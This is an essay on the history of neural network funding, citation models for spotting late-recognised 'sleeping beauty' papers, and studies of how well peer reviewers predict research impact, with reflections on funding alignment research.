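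Neural network research never had as much funding as symbolic AI. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had chosen symbolic AI and could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while ONR worked with sums of around $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI from 1964 to 1974. A colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year from various agencies, and that most of it disappeared once Congress required military research to have a military use. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

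### How the controversy closed and reopened

Olazaran describes these events as the closure of a controversy. Scientists can always reinterpret a result, so an argument usually ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered single-layer machines, but people treated them as discrediting all neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected to this in a 1970 review, with little effect. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official story, that Minsky and Papert had shown the approach was hopeless, to symbolic AI's need for legitimacy as it became an institution.

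This account's weakness is its premise, taken from the sociology of science, that technical superiority results from the closure of a controversy and so can't cause it. That rules out in advance that the critics won partly because they had the better case. Olazaran's own interviews suggest that they did. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group left three years before the book came out because they could not train hidden layers. Even Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron at ONR, thought a larger one would be pointless. But the interviews also support Olazaran on what happened next. By 1972 Werbos had an answer to the technical objection, but almost nobody with influence wanted to hear it.

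The controversy reopened in the mid-1980s. Symbolic AI was struggling with speech and common sense, computers had become much cheaper, and backpropagation removed the best-known objection to neural networks. According to a count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A meeting in 1985 drew 60 people, one in 1987 drew 1,500, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200. At one of the early meetings, Widrow heard a speaker mention his work from 1963. He had to raise his hand because nobody there recognised him.

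A study for DARPA, formerly ARPA, proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years. The manager in charge called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months.

### The second decline and the Canadian bet

Neural networks began to fall out of favour again in the mid-1990s. Rival methods such as support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples, had a cleaner theory and often did as well on the small datasets of the time. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, remarked that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

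The approach kept working in a few places. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues called backpropagation the best example of successful gradient-based learning and showed how well it could read handwriting. Their system for reading cheques was already in commercial use. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt advised users above all to get as large a training set as possible, advice that turned out to matter far beyond documents. They enlarged their own set by adding distorted copies of the images.

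The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had supported Hinton since 1987, and its fellowship was one of his reasons for moving to Canada, according to CIFAR. In 2004 it approved a new programme led by Hinton, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The programme aimed to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its early members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A summer school with 28 students followed in 2005.

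The programme's budget was about $10 million over ten years. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes to CIFAR, was a physician by training and could not judge the technical arguments as a computer scientist would. He noticed that a room of about 15 scientists from different fields went quiet whenever Hinton spoke, and he liked their ambition and willingness to risk their reputations. Most computer scientists thought the idea was crazy. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, four years before its first famous success.

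That success came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. A network from Hinton's group in Toronto was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Specialists had seen signs of a revival a little earlier. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about a major machine-learning conference, reported four sessions on neural networks and noted that researchers were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural".

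CIFAR deserves a good deal of credit for keeping the group together, though it has good reason to attribute the result to its own foresight. Other people made the graphics chips and assembled the photographs, and Hinton had other funding too. It's hard to say how much later the result would have come without CIFAR.

### Which explanations hold up?

**Prejudice and institutional power** explain some of the wait. The NIPS figures and Minsky's dismissal of Werbos are consistent with this. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the lean years, complained of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert while he was at MIT. But the prejudice was strongest in the United States. Neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe, and Japan had notable groups too. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 gave such work as much attention as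 symbolic AI. If American hostility had been the main obstacle, one might expect researchers elsewhere to have broken through in the 1970s. They didn't, though many were trying to model the brain and had less reason to look for a general training method.

**Wrong assumptions about neurons** explain more of the delay. Since the 1940s researchers had modelled the neuron as an on-off device, and Widrow later said that backpropagation could not have worked with the sharp thresholds his group used. Werbos told Minsky that real neurons fire in volleys whose strength varies continuously, which would justify a smooth function. Minsky replied that everyone in the field knew otherwise. Control engineers didn't have this problem because they worked with quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed and position. But these assumptions can't be the whole explanation, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book had discussed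 units with continuous outputs and nobody combined them with the chain rule.

**Obscure publication** explains why so many people had to reinvent the method. Linnainmaa's thesis attracted hardly any citations before the 2010s. But Werbos explained his version to Minsky in person, and Rumelhart reinvented it within a few years of taking an interest in the subject. The method was fairly easy to rediscover once someone wanted it. Searching for sleeping beauties would not have helped, because researchers read the 1986 paper at once and cited it instead of its predecessors.

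**Missing computing power and data** best explains the wait from 1986 to 2012, but it explains the wait before 1986 poorly. Minsky told Olazaran that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert, his co-author, said that the 1986 demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Papert was arguing that they were unimpressive, but the arithmetic supports his claim. A small network for exclusive or has nine adjustable numbers, so each repetition needs a few hundred operations at most. A large computer in 1970 could have done 100,000 repetitions in minutes.

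Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors do a few operations at a time, while a neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications that can happen at once. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed mainly for video games, are good at doing many such operations in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team trained one of the same size on three machines with four GPUs each. The winning ImageNet network needed only two GPUs, as Computer Architecture Today notes.

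*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) disputes the idea of a lottery. It argues that the winners are not arbitrary, because successful techniques adapt general principles of intelligence, which brains share, to whatever hardware exists. Both sides agree that neural networks needed suitable machines to show their strength. They disagree about whether another approach would have won on different machines, and we can't rerun history to find out. Either way, a funder in 1995 would have seen the same mediocre results from a good idea without suitable hardware as from a bad idea.

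### Would more money have brought success forward?

Werbos recalled living on soybean soup during his doctorate because his support had run out. With a very small grant in 1975, such as a fellowship, and a collaborator who worked on neural networks, he could plausibly have produced something like the 1986 paper a decade sooner.

No grant in 1975 could have produced the ImageNet result. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. If that rate held throughout, the computing power of the two GPUs in the winning 2012 entry, which cost roughly $1,000 together, would have cost about $2.5 million in 1995 and $25 billion in 1975. These figures are rough, but no plausible correction makes the 1975 cost affordable. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a history of the affair, similarly argues that neural networks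 20 years earlier would probably have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon.

A government or a large company could have afforded the 1995 figure. It would also have had to pay for data, because ImageNet's million or so training photographs came from the web, which barely existed in 1995. Handwriting or recorded speech would have been easier to collect. A patient funder might therefore have sped up progress by a few years if it had been willing to spend millions on scaling up a method that most experts considered exhausted.

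The boom of the late 1980s is a reason not to expect too much from funding. Neural networks had money, enthusiasm and a working algorithm, and by 1990 about 300 vendors sold neural network products. The field still went out of favour within a few years. Funding may have kept people in the field who were useful later, but it did not make computers faster.

Marvin Denicoff, who helped run ONR's funding in this area, had a theory that any programme produces 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years. After that, researchers keep asking for one more year and one more million dollars. Denicoff had heard this request so often that he gave it little weight. The neural network researchers who asked for more time turned out to be right, but they needed decades.

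### What a funder could have seen

The clearest of three signs that look impressive now is that backpropagation removed an obstacle researchers had already named. Hawkins described it in 1961, Widrow's group spent years on it, and *Perceptrons* made it famous. Anyone could have checked whether Werbos's method removed it by programming a small network and testing it on the exclusive-or function. A funder could have ordered that test without taking a view on the nature of intelligence.

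Engineers were also already using closely related methods. Control theorists had the chain rule calculation in the early 1960s. From the mid-1960s, telephone equipment used Widrow's training rule for a single layer to help cancel echoes, and the rule later became standard in modems. This showed that learning from small error corrections was useful in practice, but it gave little evidence about networks with hidden layers.

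At the time, it was much harder to see that several people had invented backpropagation independently. They worked in separate fields and used different names for it, such as Werbos's "dynamic feedback". As late as 1981, a funder would have had to read control theory, numerical analysis and political forecasting to notice the repetition. Parker and LeCun had also invented it by 1985, but by then the wait was nearly over.

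Between 1995 and 2011 the signs were different. Neural networks were reading cheques, they improved with more data, and a small group of respected scientists kept working on them despite some harm to their careers. Silverman relied mainly on these scientists' persistence, which is also the easiest of the three signs to find in a hopeless project.

### Programmes that looked just as good

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, called the temptation to write history backward "omnipresent and perennial". Knowing how a story ends makes the ending seem predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Survivorship bias makes this worse, because people study the ideas that won and seldom check whether the losers had shown the same signs. In this case many of them had:

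| Programme | What looked promising | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic vision, 1960s | Recognised simple blocks when neural networks were stuck, and won over the Stanford Research Institute group | Never coped well with ordinary scenes |
| Alexey Ivakhnenko's layered networks, from 1965 | Trained many layers, one at a time, when Western researchers thought this was the main obstacle | Found some users but did not become the basis of modern AI |
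| Expert systems, 1980s | Solved real commercial problems with rules taken from human specialists | Proved costly to maintain and went out of fashion |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, from 1981 | Had $850 million and a plan to overcome the limits of one-step-at-a-time computers | Ended in the 1990s far short of its goals |
| The Connection Machine, 1980s | Used thousands of simple processors at once, as neural networks need | Its maker went bankrupt in 1994 |
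| Boltzmann machines, from 1983 | Trained hidden units, with an elegant theory from physics | Learned too slowly, though later variants helped to revive deep networks in the 2000s |

Ivakhnenko's work is the most awkward case for anyone who trusts these signs. Schmidhuber lists it as the first adaptive network with many layers. It removed the named obstacle 20 years before Rumelhart and colleagues did, so a funder looking for that sign in 1965 would have chosen it. The Connection Machine was even the kind of computer that neural networks would later need, but it arrived too early for its investors.

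Backing symbolic AI in 1965 was also reasonable on the evidence. Symbolic AI was making visible progress, while neural networks had stalled on a problem that their own supporters could not solve. A funder could not have chosen between the two by looking for exaggerated promises, since both attracted them. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying this.

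In the example with Directions A and B, a funder who starts from the medical base rate needs evidence about 20 times as common among eventual successes as among failures to break even. Even a sign that every success shows is strong enough only if at most one failure in 20 shows it. Nobody seems to have counted how many abandoned AI programmes had a method in use elsewhere, or several independent inventors, but the table suggests the share was higher than one in 20.

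Removing a named obstacle is probably stronger evidence than the others, because a quick experiment can confirm it. Someone who had programmed the method in Werbos's 20 pages in 1972 would have known within weeks that a network with hidden units could learn exclusive or. That result would have been enough to justify a second grant, though it would not have shown that the approach needed another 40 years of progress in computers.

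## Can citation data pick out late-recognised work in advance?

Computers can score millions of papers cheaply, so a reliable early sign in the citation record would let a funder search for neglected work without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers have become fairly good at forecasting how many citations a paper will receive, but their forecasts are less accurate for papers that have not yet attracted attention, which are the ones the funder needs to find.

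### How the forecasts work

Most citation models start from *cumulative advantage*: researchers come across a much-cited paper more often, so they cite it more. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out what this alone would do to a new field. Suppose each new paper picks its references at random, with a chance proportional to an earlier paper's citations plus a constant *r*, so that uncited papers have some chance too. Let *t* be a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the field's first paper to 1 for its latest. Its expected number of citations is

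γ(t) = r × (t^(−1 ÷ (α − 1)) − 1)

where α is a second constant, which depends on *r* and on the number of references per paper. With the values that fit network theory best (r = 6.38 and α = 2.28), a paper one hundredth of the way through the sequence can expect about 227 citations. A paper halfway through can expect fewer than five, whatever it contains. The real field looked much like this. Among 2,407 papers from 1998 to 2008, the first tenth averaged 101 citations and the second tenth 26.

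This model leaves out quality, and papers in it never go out of date. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, added both. In their model, a paper's chance of another citation at age *t* is proportional to three things multiplied together:

- the citations it already has (cumulative advantage)
- an ageing curve, which rises and then falls as the paper's novelty fades
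- its *fitness*, a single number for how strongly other researchers respond to it.

Solving the model gives the total number of citations by age *t*:

c(t) = m × [e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)) − 1]

Here *m* is the typical number of references in a paper, set to 30, and λ is fitness, adjusted for the growth of the literature. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. μ determines when the citations arrive, and σ determines how spread out they are. As the paper ages, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m × (e^λ − 1), which depends only on fitness. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations and one with λ = 2 with about 192.

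To make a forecast, Wang and colleagues fitted λ, μ and σ to a paper's citations from its first five years and extended the curve. The citation counts of 93.5% of physics papers from the 1960s were within the predicted range 25 years later. That is impressive, but only 0.1% of barely cited papers awaken, so the model could miss every sleeping beauty and still have 6.5% of papers outside its range.

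### Why late starters slip through

The formula can describe a paper that rises late, but only once the rise has happened. Take two invented papers, with times in years:

| | λ | e^μ | σ | Citations at 5 years | At 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor paper | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Late riser | 2 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 106 | 192 |

After five years, the late riser and the minor paper each have about three citations. The late riser's citations arrive slightly later, but three are too few for their timing to be very informative. Minor papers are also far more common, so a sensible forecaster would predict that both papers are minor, and such predictions would nearly always be right.

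Ke and colleagues argue that in all such models, a paper that isn't cited early will never collect many citations. The table shows that this is too strong for the fitness formula, but it is a fair description of forecasts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for delayed impact. Their example is Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades later, when network science emerged. To predict that rise from the early record, a forecaster would have had to predict the emergence of network science.

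Late risers can look ordinary even among papers that start well. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and sorted them by the shape of their citation curves. The 374 latest risers received only 7% of their citations in the first two years. Their counts at that point did not differ significantly from the other groups', yet each had about a 60% chance of ending up in the top tenth of the sample. Even with ten years of data, the fitness model was off by about 40% on average for these papers. This was an easy version of the problem, because every paper in the sample had at least ten citations in its first five years.

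Other methods favour papers that are cited early more directly. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) uses two predictors, the journal's impact factor and the number of citations after one year, so a neglected paper in a minor journal does badly on both.

Newman had a cleverer idea, which was to compare each paper only with others on the same topic from around the same time:

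z = (paper's citations − average for its peers) ÷ standard deviation for its peers

This removes the first-mover advantage. In 2008 Newman used it to pick promising papers on network theory, and checked them five years later in *Prediction of highly cited papers* (Newman, 2013). The top 50 had gained a median of 238 citations, 15 times as many as comparison groups. That figure probably overstates the method's success, because each comparison group matched the top 50 only in total citations at the start, and a few famous papers could supply most of that total while the typical paper had very few. Growth relative to each paper's own starting count is a fairer measure, and the chosen papers still did more than twice as well on it.

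Newman published the forecast before its outcome was known, which is rare in this literature. But Newman left out papers with fewer than five citations, because one or two early citations can produce a high *z* by luck. The method finds papers that are already rising faster than their peers, so it would miss a sleeping beauty, whose citations haven't started to rise.

### Signs that might come earlier

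**Unusual combinations of references** are visible on the day a paper appears. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) examined 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and found that only 11% cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together. They gave more weight to pairs from distant fields and called the top 1% of papers in each field "highly novel".

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. After 14 years, the odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were 40% higher for highly novel papers than for comparable papers with no new combinations. This is good evidence that short-term citation counts undervalue novel work, but novelty is a weak basis for choosing papers. If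 an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

**Citations from patents** could show that an inventor has found a use for a paper that scientists are ignoring. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) examined papers that received at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. Patents cited 16% of these papers in physics and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. However, the first patent citation came an average of 13.7 years after publication in physics and 11.8 years in engineering and computer science, so in many cases it came too late to identify the paper before scientists began citing it. The number of citations in the first ten years did not predict later impact.

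*Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2019) added a control group. From 20,000 papers in *Science* and *Nature* with at least 200 citations each, it compared the 200 whose recognition was most delayed with the 200 whose citations peaked and faded fastest. Patents cited 99 of the delayed papers and 70 of the fast ones. For 69 of those 99, the first citing patent was filed before the paper's awakening. But every paper in the study had become highly cited, so the comparison can't show how often patents cite papers that stay ignored.

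Filing dates also make patent citations look like an earlier signal than they were. The study's main example is a 1970 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith, which described all possible proteins as points in a space where neighbours differ by one mutation. It drew ten citations in 15 years, and citations picked up in 1987. A patent that cites it has a priority date of July 1986, but the patent did not come out until October 1998, and an examiner, not the inventors, added the citation. A funder searching patents in 1986 would therefore not have found the citation.

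Scientists usually notice a paper before inventors do. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) found that US patents had cited only 4% of biomedical papers, and that the first patent citation typically came seven years after the first citation from another paper. The papers inventors discovered late were also mostly different from those scientists discovered late, with only a 5% overlap between the top 1% of each group.

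**Early citations from other fields** might help identify late-recognised work, since Ke and colleagues found that most top sleeping beauties owe their eventual fame to other disciplines. However, they counted citations over each paper's whole history. Most of those citations came after the awakening, so they show where recognition came from, not whether there were early hints of it. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 study of computer science by Dey and others, in which a paper's potential to attract citations from several fields was the best predictor of late recognition. Even so, a paper with three citations in ten years may have one from another field by chance.

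### What the machine-learning systems predict

Newer systems combine many such signs or analyse the text itself. Their accuracy figures mean little unless the reader knows what developers trained the systems to predict.

DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT introduced in 2021, uses patterns in how a paper's influence spreads through a network of papers, authors and institutions. It uses them to predict which papers will be in the top 5% by centrality in that network five years after publication, according to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*. In a blinded test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies. It also found 60% of "hidden gems", papers that reached the top 5% but that a simple citation cut-off would have missed, and it found some of them within a year of publication.

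Finding hidden gems could be useful to an investor, but DELPHI's hidden gems are papers about to become influential. A paper that everyone ignored for ten years is labelled a failure in its training data. Its target is also 50 times as common as an awakening, because 5% of papers meet it by definition. A list of famous successes can show how many influential papers a system catches, but not how many others it wrongly flags.

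In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) forecast the success of ideas before anyone writes a paper about them. They built a network of 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and linked two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both. They trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would collect at least a given number of citations, such as 100, within three years.

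Gu and Krenn measured success by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Most tests came out above 0.9. But the average pair of concepts received only 0.029 citations, because researchers never combine most concepts. Much of the system's skill was in predicting which pairs anyone would study. Gu and Krenn also ran a test using only pairs that researchers later combined, in which the system had to separate those with 100 or more citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67. Among all unlinked pairs, the system's top suggestion was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

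*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts a paper's citations over one to five years from only its title, abstract and date, so a lack of early citations doesn't count against it. Li and Jacobson trained the system on arXiv preprints. For papers from early 2021, its predicted five-year citation ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. They chose not to adjust for field, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising busy topics. A paper that went largely uncited for its first five years would again count as a failure. *FAME* (2026), which describes another forecasting system, acknowledges this gap and calls for future versions to model sleeping beauties.

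None of these systems is designed to find undervalued work. If a paper is about to become popular, other people will soon supply the money and attention, so a funder who acts on the forecast gains a year or two at most. If many funders relied on such forecasts, more money would also go to work that resembles recent successes.

### How many flags would be false?

Suppose someone built a good test for late recognition, one that catches 90% of the barely cited papers that will awaken and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. If 1 barely cited paper in 1,000 awakens, as in medicine, then 100 out of 100,000 will awaken. The test would flag 90 of those and 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only about 1 in 57 flagged papers would awaken.

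| Share of late risers caught | Share of others flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 57 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 12 |
| 50% | 1% | 50 | 999 | 21 |
| 16% | 4% | 16 | 3,996 | 251 |

The third test misses half of the late risers, but its flags are far more reliable than the first test's, because nearly all false flags come from the huge number of papers that never awaken. The last row uses a patent citation as the test, based on van Raan's physics figures and the assumption that every citation came in time.

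A flag from the first test raises a paper's chance of awakening from 0.1% to about 1.8%. This is slightly below the 2.1% at which Direction B broke even in the earlier example, so a flag alone would not justify a grant. At $100,000 per grant, a funder who backed every flagged paper would spend about $5.7 million for each one that awoke.

The same test would be very useful for deciding what to read. If a first look takes ten minutes, a reader who checks only flagged papers would spend nine to ten hours per future success, compared with 167 hours without the test. If the reader then keeps 80% of the future successes and rejects 90% of the other flagged papers, about 1 in 8 of the remaining papers would be a future success, and a small pilot grant might make sense. Reaching that rate requires a reader who can recognise value that others have missed, and whose mistakes differ from the test's.

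### What carries over to alignment

Alignment is a young field, and most of its papers haven't existed long enough to go unnoticed for ten years and then be recognised. If 1 in 1,000 papers is recognised late, a collection the size of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* would contain about two, which is too few to train or test a forecasting system. A system trained on physics or medicine papers would have to transfer to a field with different citation habits.

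One of those habits is publishing on forums. Much alignment work appears on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which citation databases do not index. Li and Jacobson, for instance, count only citations from one arXiv paper to another, so a forum post cannot receive a score or add to a paper's count. A paper may therefore look ignored even though forum users discuss it constantly, and an idea that has circulated in posts for years may look new when someone writes it up as a paper. The 1986 backpropagation paper similarly collected the citations that its predecessors did not.

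Patents are unlikely to help much, because they come late and much alignment work has no obvious product to protect. The nearest equivalent might be a company's use of a technique to train its models, but companies don't have to disclose that.

Newman's *z* looks like the easiest method to borrow. Newman applied it to network theory when that field was only ten years old and had about as many papers as the *Whose Safety?* collection. A funder could compare each alignment paper with others in the same research direction from the same few months, so that the founding papers didn't dominate. But Newman found no first-mover effect for research on adult neural stem cells, apparently because it was a branch of an established field. Some alignment directions are also branches of an established field, machine learning, and the choice of peers could change the scores a lot. The method would still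 miss papers with almost no citations.

A funder in such a small field may not need a forecast. One person spending ten minutes on each paper could take a first look at all 2,182 in about nine working weeks.

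## Can expert reviewers recognise promising work that others ignore?

Nine weeks of reading would help a funder only if the reader could tell which papers deserved a second look. Specialists make such judgments when they peer-review papers and grant proposals in their own field, and several large studies have compared their scores with how the work later fared.

### Better than chance

Li and Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels rank each proposal from 0 (best) to 100. Grants ranked ten points worse received about 15% fewer citations and produced 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. These figures compare proposals from the same panel and year, and adjust for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names.

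*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-examined the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and concluded that the scores were a poor guide to grant productivity. Both analyses can be right, because citations vary far more than scores can explain. Grants averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. If citations follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that average and spread, the better-scored of two grants ten points apart would collect more citations only about 54% of the time. The spread includes differences between fields and years, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Such a small edge is useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects a year but hardly helps a donor choosing between two proposals.

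Journal reviewers can also predict to some extent which papers will be cited more. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, papers rejected by one journal and published by another drew only 40.3% as many citations as the second journal's median paper. Clancy, in *What does peer review know*, describes a study of economics journals by Card and DellaVigna, who found that reviewers' recommendations predicted citations even among papers the journals rejected, so publication in a famous journal can't explain the result.

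### Two committees, one pile of papers

Machine learning has tested its own reviewers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), the two chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS) look back on an experiment they ran there. They sent about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process:

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
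|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers. Each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, whereas a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 25.9% in 2014, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023).

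Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's private opinion of the paper. After they removed strictness, private opinion made up half of the remaining variation.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. The contrast may be partly statistical, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

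Reviewers' answers to a separate question, whether a paper might have a major impact, were slightly better predictors, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. If so, an awkwardly written paper on an unfamiliar idea is at a double disadvantage.

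They also defend some inconsistency among reviewers. Reviewers will always make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a good paper that is rejected once may be accepted on the next attempt, but if all reviewers share a prejudice against it, they will reject it every time. Werbos faced a shared prejudice in the 1970s, when one expert after another turned down backpropagation for similar reasons.

### The champions that journals turned away

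Kyle Siler and colleagues tracked 1,008 articles submitted to three leading medical journals, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest were published elsewhere. The accepted articles drew more citations on average, but the journals had rejected the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without peer review.

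The journals rejected nearly everything, so missing all of the top 14 is less damning than it sounds. If editors had picked 62 of the 819 published articles at random, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The editors also turned away most rejected articles without review, so about 11 of the 14 would have been turned away like this regardless of their quality. But if an accepted article had been three times as likely as a rejected one to reach the top 14, the chance of missing them all would have been only about 5%. The editors were therefore probably not much good at finding the very best articles, though nothing here suggests they were worse than chance. Some of the 14 may also have been excellent articles that didn't suit a clinical journal.

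### Are reviewers biased against novelty?

A bias against unfamiliar ideas would hurt neglected work more than random error, which would hurt all good work equally. In the best experiment on this bias, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers at a US medical school evaluated 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without seeing the applicants' names.

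A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that no earlier paper had combined. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. But a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. This analysis covers only the proposals from inside the university, since the researchers needed details about the applicants to adjust for their records.

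The evaluators may have been right. Very novel ideas may fail more often, and nobody observed how good the proposals were. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit their existing knowledge. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers succeeded late, which gives this explanation some support. But those papers had got past reviewers, so they may have been better than the typical novel proposal.

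The specialists closest to a proposal's topic also scored about a point lower than the most distant evaluators did, probably because they noticed more flaws. This makes it risky for a funder to compare insiders' scores with outsiders' scores. If specialists review proposals in their own alignment direction and generalists review those in another, the second direction may win merely because its reviewers missed the problems.

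### Does disagreement help?

In the medical school experiment, reviewers' scores varied no more for the most novel proposals than for the others, so a funder looking for split votes would not have found the novel ones.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations*, looked for a link between reviewer disagreement and citations in 227 biomedical grants, most of them scored by about ten reviewers. Grants with better average scores received more citations, but disagreement made no difference, whether measured by the standard deviation or by the gap between the best and worst scores.

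But the sample could hardly have contained the cases that matter most, which are proposals that one reviewer loved and the others disliked. The funder ranked applications by average score and approved only 11%, so such proposals would have had no chance. Among the funded grants, disagreement was closely related to the worst score (a correlation of 0.80) and almost unrelated to the best (0.05). The study therefore shows that a lone critic is not a sign of hidden value, but it doesn't test whether a lone enthusiast is.

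*Why do reviewers disagree* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% remained unexplained. A split vote is therefore some evidence about the proposal, but it may only show that the proposal is vague.

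Adding reviewers reduces the noise. If a single reviewer's scores have reliability *r*, meaning the share of variation that comes from real differences between proposals, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Earlier studies found that agreement between reviewers (*r*) ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, a panel would need 6 to 15 reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. If *r* is 0.3, the average of two reviewers' scores reaches only 0.46. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving depends on about two people, and their judgments aren't independent because the second reads the first one's case for the grant. Adding reviewers would not remove a bias they all share.

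### Letting one enthusiast decide

Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers all give a solid proposal 7 out of 10. An unusual proposal gets a 10 from one reviewer, who sees what it could lead to, and a 5 from each of the other four, who see its flaws. Its average is 6, so it ranks below the solid proposal even if the first reviewer is right and the work would be extremely valuable.

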